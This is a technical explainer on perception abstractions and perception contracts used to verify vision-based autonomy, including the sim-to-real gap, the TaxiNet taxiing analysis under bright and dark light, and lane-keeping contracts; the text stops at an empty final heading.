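# Perception abstractions outside the operational design domain and the gap between simulation and reality

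## Perception abstractions and the conditions under which they hold

A perception abstraction is a simple model that stands in for a camera and its neural network when engineers try to prove that a self-driving car, an aircraft or a robot is safe. It maps each true situation of the machine, such as a car's distance from the middle of its lane, to the readings the network may give in that situation. Engineers use the abstraction because the camera and network themselves are too large for a mathematical proof. They have to estimate it from data, usually a fixed set of images for which the true situation is on record. The proof therefore applies to the vehicle only to the extent that the world it drives in resembles those images.

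### The closed loop

Lane-keeping assist is the everyday case. A camera behind the windscreen takes a picture of the road. A neural network turns the picture into a number, the car's estimated distance from the lane centre. A controller turns that number into a steering command, the car moves, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a cycle as four equations:

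$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

The state $s_t$ is the car's true position at time step $t$, and $e_t$ is everything else that affects the image, such as light, rain or dirt on the lens. These other factors vary at random with an unknown distribution $E$. The sensor $g$ produces the image $o_t$, the network $h$ produces the state estimate $\hat{s}_t$, the controller $\pi$ produces the command $u_t$, and the dynamics $f$ give the next state.

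The last equation feeds the first, making this a closed loop, so an error can affect later inputs, unlike in a program that sorts holiday photos. If the network places the car 30 cm too far left, the controller steers right, and the next picture comes from a position the car would otherwise never have reached, where the network may be less accurate. Determining whether the car stays in its lane therefore requires analysing the whole loop, not just measuring the network's accuracy on a test set.

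Controllers and vehicle dynamics can be complicated, but existing verification methods can handle them, according to the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025). The difficult parts of the loop are $g$ and $h$.

Verifying a network means proving something about its output for every input in some set, and the computation required grows very quickly. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes current methods as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. Researchers benchmark these methods on collections of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and the computation needed by precise methods grows exponentially even on medium-sized networks. Faster tools would still not settle what to prove, because nobody can define a lane marking in pixel values.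 One would like to prove that the network's estimate is close to the car's true position, but that position is a fact about the road and is not part of the network's definition.

Predicting the pixels a camera will record on a road requires a model of the camera and of everything in front of it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) point out that an aircraft's camera can produce many different images from the same position on a taxiway, depending on light, weather and temporary sensor faults. Mitra and colleagues describe one attempt to model the camera, which used an idealised pinhole camera in a synthetic world made of triangles. The analysis took about an hour for the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A later version scales much better, but scenes made of triangles are still much simpler than real streets,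 with their changing light and weather.

### Two kinds of abstraction

A perception abstraction avoids both obstacles by treating the camera and network as a single box that takes the true state as input and outputs an estimate. It only has to describe which estimates the box produces in each state, not how it produces them.

A *probabilistic abstraction* gives each possible estimate a probability. Engineers divide the states into a finite number of bins and run the network on images with labels, a label being the true state in which the camera took the image. They then count, in a table called a confusion matrix, how often each estimate came up in each true state. If $C(s,\hat{s})$ is the count for true state $s$ and estimate $\hat{s}$, the abstraction is

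$$\alpha(s,\hat{s}) = \frac{C(s,\hat{s})}{\sum_{\hat{s}'} C(s,\hat{s}')}$$

If the network is given 1,000 images from the lane centre and outputs "centre" for 900 of them, "left" for 60 and "right" for 40, the row for the lane centre is 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The controller and the dynamics are known, so each estimate leads to a definite next state, and the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum of $\alpha(s,\hat{s})$ over all estimates for which $f(s,\pi(\hat{s})) = s'$. The loop is now a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Software called a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state, such as "off the road". The size of the chain does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

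Probabilities estimated from counts are inexact, so some researchers replace each one with a range. This produces an interval Markov model, and the model checker searches for the worst case the ranges allow.

The other kind is the *perception contract*, which gives a set of allowed estimates for each state and no probabilities. The simplest contract is an error bound, $|s - \hat{s}| \le r$. More useful ones allow large errors where they do no harm and only small errors near the edge of the lane. Engineers choose the sets so that they can prove the loop safe as long as every estimate stays inside, then check this condition against data. The proof can draw on decades of work on control systems without neural networks. But a contract is either met or broken, so when a network breaks it now and then, engineers can't use it to measure how unsafe the system has become. Watson, Alur and colleagues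 (2025) prefer probabilities for this reason in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*.

Data connects either kind of abstraction to the actual car. Mitra and colleagues stress that no one can verify a contract by examining the network, because a contract relates the network's output to the actual situation in which the image was taken, and the same goes for a table of probabilities.

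### What has to hold outside the dataset

The operational design domain (ODD) specifies the environments in which a system's designers intend it to work safely, for example certain roads in daylight without snow. This is roughly how Mitra and colleagues use the term. An environment condition is one state of those surroundings, such as bright light or darkness. The dataset used to build a perception abstraction may not match the ODD. If the ODD permits driving in daylight but every image was taken around noon, a car driving in daylight at six in the evening is within its ODD, but the abstraction does not cover its conditions.

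To their credit, Păsăreanu and colleagues write down what their analysis takes for granted. The distribution of images reaching the network stays fixed over time, and the test images for every state are independent samples from it. Spelled out for a system that meets several environment conditions, this comes to the following:

- in each state and each condition, the images in deployment have the same distribution as those in the dataset;
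- the network's errors depend only on the current state (and condition), with no memory of earlier frames;
- the dataset has enough images for each state.

The requirement of equal distributions applies only to the images within each state. The car may visit states more or less often than they appear in the dataset, because the abstraction has a separate row for each state. A change in lighting can be enough to make the images within a state differ from those in the dataset. Watson and colleagues built separate abstractions for bright and dark conditions after finding that one aircraft-taxiing network estimated heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. Their method relies on an expert to list the conditions beforehand and supply a dataset for each, so an unlisted condition has no abstraction. Engineers can't simply add noise to existing images to represent missing weather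 conditions, because simple image perturbations often fail to describe a real change of weather, according to the National Academies' report.

The requirement that errors have no memory is easier to overlook, and violating it can make the computed probabilities wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose a car leaves its lane only if the network misses a drift in five consecutive frames, and the network misses 10% of frames. In a Markov chain, each miss is independent of the last, so five in a row have a probability of $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. But if all the misses come from low sun, which shines into the lens on one stretch of road in ten and causes a miss in every frame there, the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 10. The confusion matrix still shows 10% misses, so the Markov chain underestimates the probability by a factor of ten thousand. Adding more images to the matrix wouldn't correct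 this, because the 10% rate is already right.

This example is invented, but the mechanism is real. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, traces a hazardous left turn to repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle, which add up to a wrong estimate of its speed. It considers rain or snow as a shared cause of a run of such errors. A separate abstraction for low sun would fix the invented case, but only if someone had anticipated that condition. Mitra and colleagues note that many of the techniques they survey treat perception one frame at a time, and they leave models that account for sequences to future work.

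A small number of images gives only a loose bound on a network's error rate. If the network makes no error on ten images from some state, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval at 95% confidence still allows a true error rate of up to 31%. After 1,000 images without an error, the limit is below 0.4%. Wider bins contain more images, but Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that the confidence interval covers only the average over the bin, while the network may detect an obstacle far more reliably at one end than at the other. They therefore fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and widen each interval by as much as the curve changes across the bin.

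The method was tested on an automatic braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 500 test runs the car hit the obstacle 330 times, which puts the true chance of a crash between 62% and 70%. An abstraction built from the raw counts missed the true safety probability at every bin width tested, although it drew on 181,000 images. Neighbouring frames from one run look much alike, so these images carry much less information than 181,000 independent samples would. The widened intervals contained the true value at every bin width, but they were rather loose when the bins were large. That guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the real detection probability does.

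What happens to a proof when one of these conditions fails? Peper and colleagues state their guarantee for the original environment in a form that makes the answer visible. With $D$ for the dataset, $\tau$ for a random run of the system, $M_E$ for the system in environment $E$ and $\varphi$ for the safety property, it reads

$$\Pr_{D}\Big[\Pr_{\tau \sim M_E}(\tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

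The inner probability is the probability that a run of the car is safe, which is at least $1-\beta$. The outer probability accounts for the chance that the sampled images were unrepresentative. Both apply only to $E$, so they don't cover a car driving in some other environment $E'$. Collecting ten times as many images from $E$ can make $\delta$ smaller, but it doesn't extend the theorem to $E'$. Peper and colleagues say that the guarantee has no meaningful value in a new environment until someone has reconciled that environment with the old one.

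The proof therefore shows only that if perception behaves as the abstraction describes, the car stays in its lane with a given probability. If perception behaves differently, the proof is still valid, but the car may be safe or unsafe. This problem is harder to catch than an error in the proof, because rechecking the proof will not reveal it. The system may also give no warning. The National Academies' report lists the failure of systems to recognise that they have left their ODD among the reasons why meaningful safety metrics for the learned component are so hard to obtain.

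### The sim-to-real gap

The main reason to estimate an abstraction in one environment and use it in another is that labels are easier to get in the first. A simulator places the car, so the true state is known for every image, whereas on a real road someone has to measure it. In this case, $E$ is the simulator and $E'$ is the road.

The difference between the two is the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, divide it into two main parts. The dynamics gap is a difference in movement: from the same state and with the same command, the real machine ends up somewhere else than the simulated one, because of friction, say, or a sagging battery. The perception gap is a difference in sensor data from the same state:

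$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_{\text{real}}}\Big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution of simulated images in state $s$, $O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution of real ones, and $D$ is an unspecified measure of the distance between two distributions. The formula averages that distance over the states that occur in reality. The dynamics gap has the same form, but it compares next states instead of images and averages over both states and commands. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish both gaps from the *performance gap*, which is the difference in how well the same controller performs in simulation and in reality. A controller that tolerates errors can have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large.

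$G_{\text{perc}}$ is too strict for building a perception abstraction in that it compares images, whereas an abstraction concerns the network's estimates. Rendered asphalt may look wrong to a person without changing the network's output. For the usual choices of $D$, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, passing both sets of images through the same network cannot increase the distance between them. A simulator can therefore be good enough for this purpose without being photorealistic. $G_{\text{perc}}$ is also too lenient, because it is an average and an abstraction needs simulation and reality to agree in each state. A car spends nearly all its time near the lane centre, so the average can be small even if the simulator is badly wrong at the edge of the lane, where the outcome of a safety proof is likely to be decided. A perception abstraction also does not address the dynamics gap, which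 is in the model $f$.

Mitra and colleagues end their survey by noting that engineers often build abstractions of perception from an offline dataset, so the resulting assurances are valid only while the deployed system stays within a narrow operational design domain. Labelled data are plentiful in simulation but expensive to collect in the real world, and the simulation may not reflect the place where the system will operate. They suggest that future work could look for ways to combine a large amount of simulated data with a small amount of labelled real data into an abstraction that is useful in practice, but they don't propose a method. Pooling the two datasets, the obvious method, doesn't work. If 100,000 rendered images and 500 real ones go into a single confusion matrix, the real ones make up half a percent of the counts, so the confidence intervals are narrow but centred near the error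 rate on simulated images.

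## An aircraft taxiing system in bright and dark light

Pooling images can give misleading results even when they all come from one simulator. An experimental Boeing system uses a camera and a neural network called TaxiNet to steer an aircraft along the painted centreline of a taxiway. Watson and colleagues separated the bright images from the dark ones in a TaxiNet set that an earlier team had pooled. The computed probability of an error was a tenth of the pooled figure in bright light and nearly double it in the dark.

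### TaxiNet and its fifteen states

TaxiNet uses a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). From a single image, it estimates the *cross-track error*, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the *heading error*, the angle between its nose and the centreline. On the test images of Păsăreanu and colleagues, these estimates are off by 1.185 m and 7.86° on average. Those errors are large, since the main requirement Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

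To model the system as a Markov chain with a finite number of states, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the 16 m width of the taxiway into five strips of 3.2 m. An aircraft is centred if it is within 1.6 m of the centreline, left or right if it is up to 4.8 m away, and far left or far right if it is up to 8 m away. Heading has three bins of about 23° each (straight, left and right), which gives fifteen combinations of position and heading. There are also two kinds of error state. An aircraft more than 8 m from the centreline has left the taxiway, and one that has turned more than 35° is difficult to manoeuvre back. TaxiNet never outputs an error state, because its outputs are scaled to stay inside these limits, but the aircraft can still end up in one.

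It matters here whether the images are photographs or renderings, but Păsăreanu and colleagues say only that Boeing shared them and that they are representative. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues' *Case Study* (2021), describes a Boeing network that also has 24 layers and takes images of the same size. It says that developers typically train and test such networks in the flight simulator X-Plane. Its two image sets, of 13,885 and 2,777, total 16,662. The 11,108 test images in the 2023 paper and a further 5,554 in its extended version add up to the same number, which suggests that one collection was divided in two different ways.

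Other work on TaxiNet also uses simulated images. Fremont and colleagues show example inputs rendered in X-Plane, although Boeing did not tell them which images it had used for training. Byun and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, collected their own TaxiNet images in X-Plane to avoid the cost of operating a real aircraft. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which uses the same five-by-three division, relies on 5,500 simulator images. The test images are therefore almost certainly simulated, so "bright" and "dark" below refer to renderings.

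### From a table of counts to a probability

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on all 11,108 images and compared each estimate with the label. These are their counts for heading, with each row also converted to percentages:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) | 2,101 |
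| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

The percentages are the perception abstraction for heading, and they are lopsided. TaxiNet recognises a left heading almost every time but a right heading about half the time, and it classifies nearly a third of straight headings as left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position causes the imbalance.

They made a similar five-by-five table for position. To keep the model small they treated the two estimates as independent, so the probability of a combined estimate is one entry from each table multiplied together:

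$$\alpha\big((c,h),(\hat c,\hat h)\big) = \alpha_{\text{cte}}(c,\hat c)\;\alpha_{\text{he}}(h,\hat h)$$

Here $c$ and $h$ are the true position and heading bins, and the hats mark the estimates. A simple controller picks a command for each estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft gives the next state for each command. The transition probabilities $P(s,s')$ then follow as in the lane-keeping example. To get the probability $p_k(s)$ of reaching an error within $k$ moves from a safe state $s$, one starts from the probability for one move fewer:

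$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p_{k-1}(s')$$

The recursion starts from $p_0 = 0$ in every safe state, and $p$ is always 1 in an error state. PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, computes it in less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30.

*Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, 2023) presents a smaller model of the same system, with three position bins instead of five. Suppose the aircraft is centred and straight, but TaxiNet's estimate is "centred, heading left". The controller steers right to correct a left turn that the aircraft never made. The aircraft is now right of the centreline and heading further right. In the smaller model, only three of the nine possible estimates will make the controller steer it back: "centred, heading right", "right, straight" and "right, heading right". After any of the other six,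 the controller goes straight or turns right again, and the next state is an error.

With five position bins, the aircraft has more room, and if it starts centred and straight it needs at least three bad moves in a row to leave the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results without printing the values, but working through their published model code by hand for three moves gives a probability of about 0.9% of leaving the taxiway and 1.7% of turning too far. Three moves is a short trip, but they argue that a short horizon is enough because a separate planning layer sets waypoints and this system steers only from one waypoint to the next.

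### Confidence intervals and run-time guards

The percentages in the table are estimates from a finite sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the probability of an error. They used a tool named FACT, which treats each probability in the chain as an unknown and uses the raw counts as evidence about it. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals stay below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for turning too far. The team could not analyze more than three moves within two hours. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as a left heading mistaken for a right one. With no such case in 2,101 images, the true rate is probably below 0.2%, but it may not be zero.

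These intervals account only for sampling error. Adding up the diagonal of the heading table gives an overall accuracy of 70.0%, and with 11,108 independent images the 95% interval is 69.1% to 70.9%. The accuracies that Watson and colleagues found for each kind of light, 91.25% and 53.87%, are far outside this interval. More images with the same mix of light would have narrowed the interval around 70%, which is not the accuracy in either kind of light.

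Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to make the system safer with a *run-time guard*, a check on each image before the controller acts on it. They used a tool called Prophecy to find rules of the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the estimate is probably off by more than 1 m or 5°". When an image matches one of the rules, the system discards it and reads the camera again. After $M$ failures in a row, it aborts and hands control to a fallback, such as the pilot.

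Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check. The team built new confusion matrices from these images alone and ran the same analysis. With the new matrices, the hand calculation for three moves gives a risk of about 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far. The guard therefore cuts both risks by roughly half, but it also rejects nearly one image in five.

### What changes when the light is known

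Watson and colleagues built separate confusion matrices for bright and dark light, dropping the assumption that position and heading errors are independent. Each matrix has a row and a column for each of the fifteen states.

For an aircraft that is centred and straight, TaxiNet gave the correct estimate for 964 images in bright light and "centred, heading left" for 44. In the dark, the counts were 499 and 621. The most frequent estimate in the dark is therefore wrong, and the controller responds to it by steering right when no correction is needed. Watson and colleagues print counts for four of the fifteen possible estimates. Among those four, the correct one accounts for 91% of the images in bright light and 44% in the dark.

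For a centred aircraft heading right, the dark images produced the correct estimate 84 times, "centred, straight" 188 times and "centred, heading left" 23 times. TaxiNet's errors in the dark therefore tend to place the nose too far left. After a needless right turn, TaxiNet is likely to estimate that the aircraft is heading straight, so the controller does not correct the turn. These errors tend to push the aircraft towards the right-hand edge, whereas random errors of the same size would partly cancel out from one step to the next.

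Some errors do no harm. When the aircraft is left of the centreline and straight, the dark images gave the correct estimate only 125 times and "centred, heading left" 765 times. But in the smaller model in Păsăreanu's slides, both estimates make the aircraft steer right, so this error does not change the steering. Harmless and dangerous errors lower an accuracy figure equally, which is a good reason to analyse the whole loop.

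Watson and colleagues then computed the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far, both of which count as errors, over two scenarios of 20 steps each. They use *scenario* to mean a fixed number of steps under one environment condition. For comparison, they included a pooled condition, in which the light at each step is chosen at random in proportion to the number of bright and dark images in the original set.

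| Light in the two scenarios | Nominal start | Start near the centreline | Start far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled, pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

"Nominal" means that the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9. The other 0.1 may be anywhere on the taxiway, and the analysis places it where the error probability is highest. This considerably raises the bright-light figure of 0.030. The far-right column shows that some start has an error probability of at least 0.215 in bright light, so placing a tenth of the weight there accounts for at least 0.0215 of the 0.030. An aircraft that definitely starts centred and straight therefore has an error probability of no more than about 1%. The same arithmetic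 for two dark scenarios gives between 50% and 54%. For such an aircraft, the contrast between bright and dark light is thus larger than the contrast between 0.030 and 0.551 in the table.

### Why the pooled figure fits neither condition

The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the correct value for a dark one. An airport that relied on it might ban the system in daylight, when it works fairly well, or permit it at night, when it fails more than half the time.

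The pooled figure of 0.307 is nearly right as an average over many aircraft in all kinds of light. If Watson and colleagues split the same 11,108 images, the heading accuracies imply that about 43% of them are bright, and the weighted average of 0.030 for bright light and 0.551 for dark is 0.33. This agreement is partly luck, because the pooled chain describes a taxiway where the light switches between bright and dark at random from one step to the next. Real light tends to stay the same for a while, and so does the quality of the network's estimates.

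Pooling bright and dark images hides which days are dangerous, and it can also make the average day look safer than it is when an accident takes more than one error. TaxiNet gets the heading wrong in 8.75% of bright images and 46.13% of dark ones, or 30% of the pool. In the pooled model, the probability of two wrong headings in a row is $0.30^2$, or 9%. If the light stays the same for both images, the probability is 0.8% on a bright day and 21% on a dark one, which averages to 12% with the same weights. The relative gap grows with the number of errors in a row. For five, the pooled model gives 0.24%, while the average over bright and dark days is 1.2%, about five times as much.

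The proportion of dark images is also arbitrary. It reflects how someone at Boeing assembled a test set, and there is no reason it should match the hours at which aircraft taxi. Doubling the number of dark images would raise the pooled probability, even with the same aircraft and network. Separate abstractions avoid this problem because each lighting condition has its own table, and the system's operator can supply the actual schedule of day and night.

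In her slides, Păsăreanu addresses the problem of an unrepresentative dataset. She answers that the analysis covers the average case, and that a system should be safe at least there. That is a sensible minimum, but it assumes that some aircraft will actually be in the dataset's average situation. This dataset pools bright and dark light, and no aircraft will taxi in the average of the two.

### A bound for any order of known conditions

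Nobody knows beforehand how long an aircraft will taxi in the sun before a cloud arrives. Watson and colleagues deal with this by summarising each scenario $i$ in two objects. The vector $b_i$ gives the probability of an error for each starting state, and the matrix $A_i$ gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state. Two scenarios in sequence then have the error vector

$$b_{12} = b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

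because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and faces the second from wherever it has ended up.

For an unknown sequence they look for a condition $\varphi$ on the aircraft's starting distribution, meaning how likely it is to be in each state. The condition must have two properties for every scenario on the list:

- from any start that satisfies $\varphi$, the probability of an error during the scenario is at most $\varepsilon$;
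- if the aircraft survives, its new distribution satisfies $\varphi$ again.

The aircraft then survives each scenario with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever came before. After $k$ scenarios in any order, the probability of an error is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For bright and dark light together, Watson and colleagues found a condition that works with $\varepsilon = 0.306$. The bound is 31% for one scenario, 52% for two and 84% for five. This guarantee is too weak for any airport to use. It also doesn't apply to every nominal start. The table gives 0.551 for two dark scenarios, which is more than 52%, so the worst nominal start cannot satisfy the condition. With bright scenarios alone, $\varepsilon$ can be as low as 0.01, and the bound after ten scenarios is just under 10%.

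The rule is useful because it applies to any sequence of bright and dark stretches. Two small datasets and two checks cover all of these sequences, including the more than one million of length 20. Adding a new condition takes one more dataset and one more check.

Suppose it rains during a single scenario. The rule requires both properties for every condition that occurs, but without labelled images from rain there is no confusion matrix, and so no $b_{\text{rain}}$ or $A_{\text{rain}}$ with which to check them. The probability of an error during the rain could be anything up to 1. The rain can also invalidate the guarantee for the dry stretches that follow. An aircraft that gets through the rain without an error may be far to the right and badly turned, in a distribution that violates $\varphi$. The limit of $\varepsilon$ then no longer applies to the next scenario, even if that scenario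 is sunny.

We can't infer that rain is probably no worse than darkness, because a wet taxiway differs from a dry one in more than brightness. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a controller that used a smaller taxiing network in 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud cover. After 20 seconds the aircraft was about 0.3 m from the centreline on average and never much more than 1 m. They still warned against relying on this result, because real taxiways have skid marks, reflective puddles and spots of paint. Kadron and colleagues found a similar feature in Boeing's images, a blue line on the ground that probably interferes with TaxiNet's estimate of position.

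The listed conditions also leave out those in between, such as dusk, and TaxiNet's errors at dusk need not lie halfway between the errors in the bright and dark tables. Watson and colleagues leave gradual shifts between conditions to future work. Their scenarios also last exactly 20 steps, so the bound does not cover a cloud that blocks the sun after seven steps unless someone repeats the analysis with shorter scenarios.

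Păsăreanu's slides describe an alternative that needs no list of conditions. The analysis assumes the network can output anything and finds which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. A monitor then stops the aircraft when the actual estimates depart from those sequences. This approach treats rain like any other disturbance, but it does not give the probability of an error in rain, and the monitor may stop the aircraft quite often.

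### Errors that last over many images

Within each kind of light, the Markov chain still draws a fresh estimate at every step. Kadron and colleagues provide evidence that TaxiNet doesn't behave this way. They used Prophecy to find patterns of neuron activity that go with wrong estimates, and looked at where the matching images occurred in the original sequence. One pattern for wrong headings matched 558 of 13,885 images, or 4%. The longest unbroken run of these was 65 images, whereas random scattering would probably produce a longest run of two or three. For wrong positions, the most common pattern had runs of up to 34.

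One would expect this when an aircraft rolls slowly past the same confusing piece of ground. The number of Markov chain steps that correspond to 65 images depends on the frame rate, so the runs can't be inserted directly into the model. But they do show that an error in one image makes an error in the next much more likely.

Assuming that readings are independent affects the guard most directly. In the model, each new camera reading fails the check with a probability of 17.9%, regardless of the last one, so three failures in a row have a probability of 0.6% and five have 0.02%, which is why the computed probability of aborting is so small. But a picture taken a moment later shows nearly the same scene, so if the first one failed the check, the next probably will too. In practice, the system could hand control to the pilot far more often than the analysis predicts.

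Lasting errors can raise or lower the error probability. If it takes five wrong estimates in a row to lose the aircraft, they make a failure much more likely, as in the low-sun example. But if two were enough in the dark, independent errors at a rate of 46% would make a failure within 40 steps almost certain, while errors that last for a whole trip would leave the other 54% of trips unharmed. Fully independent errors and errors that last for a whole trip are both extremes, and the truth presumably lies between them. It is therefore hard to say even whether 0.030 and 0.551 are too high or too low.

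### How literally to take the numbers

Watson and colleagues say that their error probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt", because they work with high-level abstractions of the actual systems. They expect more accurate models to give lower probabilities. Boeing was likewise more interested in the trends in the 2023 analysis than in the exact probabilities.

The bins are one reason for caution. The chain treats an aircraft 1.7 m from the centreline the same as one 4.7 m away, and a single wrong command can move the aircraft by a whole strip and turn it by a whole heading bin. A real controller acts on continuous estimates and can correct a small error before it grows. But the bins also hide failures. Boeing wanted the aircraft within 1.5 m of the line, while the chain registers an error only at 8 m, so an aircraft that wanders 4 m to either side for the whole trip would count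 as safe.

The comparison between the two kinds of light is more reliable than the absolute figures, because the bins, controller and aircraft model are the same for both and only the confusion matrix differs. A flaw in the shared parts would have to be very odd to produce a gap as wide as the one between 1% and 50%. One could also test the absolute figures fairly easily by letting TaxiNet steer a simulated aircraft several hundred times in each light and counting the failures. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use simulation for validation. If the simulated failure rates matched the calculated ones, this would support the choice of bins and the assumption that successive errors are independent. It would not show that the figures hold outside X-Plane, and the confusion matrices for a real taxiway would have to come from labelled images taken on one.

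## Lane keeping and landing: error bounds that define a safe operating domain

The taxiing analysis depended on how often TaxiNet makes each error and whether one error tends to follow another. The proof behind a perception contract doesn't need this information because it covers any sequence of estimates the contract allows. Wrong estimates on 65 images in a row therefore do no harm if each error is small enough. Engineers still have to measure how often the actual network satisfies the contract.

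### From the safety requirement to a set of estimates

Let $I$ be a set of states that contains no unsafe ones, $E$ the range of environment conditions, and $M(s)$ the set of estimates that the contract allows in state $s$. In the notation of the closed loop, a contract has to meet two conditions:

$$\text{conformance:}\quad h(g(s,e)) \in M(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in I,\ e \in E$$

$$\text{correctness:}\quad f(s,\pi(\hat{s})) \in I \quad \text{for every } s \in I,\ \hat{s} \in M(s)$$

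The two names come from *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Correctness involves only the controller and the dynamics, so ordinary verification tools can prove it. If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts in $I$ remains in $I$ after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. $M$ is difficult to choose. If it allows every estimate, conformance is certain but correctness fails, and if it allows only perfect estimates, the reverse happens.

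In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) choose $M$ by starting from the safety requirement. Their test vehicle is a small electric car that travels at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide and corrects its steering ten times a second. The controller steers against the estimated heading error and adds a turn of $\arctan(0.45\,\hat{d}/2.8)$ towards the lane centre, where $\hat{d}$ is the estimated distance from the centre in metres.

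With these constants, suppose the car is 1 m left of the centre and pointing straight ahead, and the requirement is that its distance from the centre must never grow. With perfect estimates, the car steers 9.1° to the right and is 4.4 cm closer to the centre a tenth of a second later. If the network gets the distance right but wrongly estimates that the car points 9.1° to the right, the controller's heading correction cancels its distance correction and the car gets no closer. Any larger error in this direction breaks the requirement. An error in the other direction is harmless because it brings the car back faster. The largest allowable error is 0.9° at 10 cm from the centre and zero at the centre.

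To fit such limits to a real network, Hsieh and colleagues divide the states into rectangular cells. In each cell, they run a linear regression on labelled images to find the network's average estimate for each true state, and they centre the allowed set on this average. An optimisation program then searches the cell for the nearest estimate that would break the requirement. The distance to that estimate becomes the set's radius, which makes the set as large as safety permits. A biased network has a smaller radius. If its heading estimates in the example were 3° too far right on average, the radius would be only about 6°.

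The allowed sets are circles in a plane with metres on one axis and radians on the other, which makes them smaller than they need to be. For the car 1 m to the left, the constants give a radius of 0.157, so the contract allows an error of 16 cm in position or 9° in heading. But some estimates that break the contract would do no harm. If the heading is right, the car will still steer towards the centre when the network reports 30 cm instead of 1 m. The method also works with other shapes, according to the journal version by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022).

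### Lane keeping and crop rows

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method with LaneNet, a popular lane detector, in the robot simulator Gazebo. They rendered roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn, with the car up to 1.2 m from the centre and up to 15° off course. They divided these states into 40, 80 or 160 cells and collected at least 300 images for each cell.

With 160 cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the contract in several of them. Hsieh and colleagues present the shares as heat maps that don't separate day from dawn. The share rises in the same cells when the test images come only from the two-lane road. LaneNet's estimates vary less with only one kind of road, so a circle of the same size contains more of them.

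With 300 images per cell, the true share in any one cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, at 90% confidence. But a proof about the whole loop needs the bound to hold in every cell the car may pass through. For all 160 cells at once, the same formula gives a margin of about 11 points at the same confidence.

Near the lane centre the share drops to zero, although the car is safest there. As in the example with a limit of zero, a car in perfect position can only get worse, so hardly any estimate satisfies a requirement that the error must never grow. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters little because the car is in no danger, which is reasonable but leaves a gap in a proof that has to cover every step. In the journal version they close the gap by allowing the error to grow as long as it stays below a fixed limit. This removes the empty cells at the centre but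 not those in two corners, where the car is in real danger because it is far to one side and pointing further out.

The second test system, CropFollow, steers a farm robot between rows of plants. The simulations covered three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. The network, vehicle and controller all differ from the car's, but the heat maps look much the same, with empty cells around the states where the robot is on course and higher shares in finer grids. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues later used symbolic learning algorithms to learn contracts for the same two applications in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). They report that the contracts generalise well to test images recorded while the systems were running.

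### Shrinking the domain until the proof works

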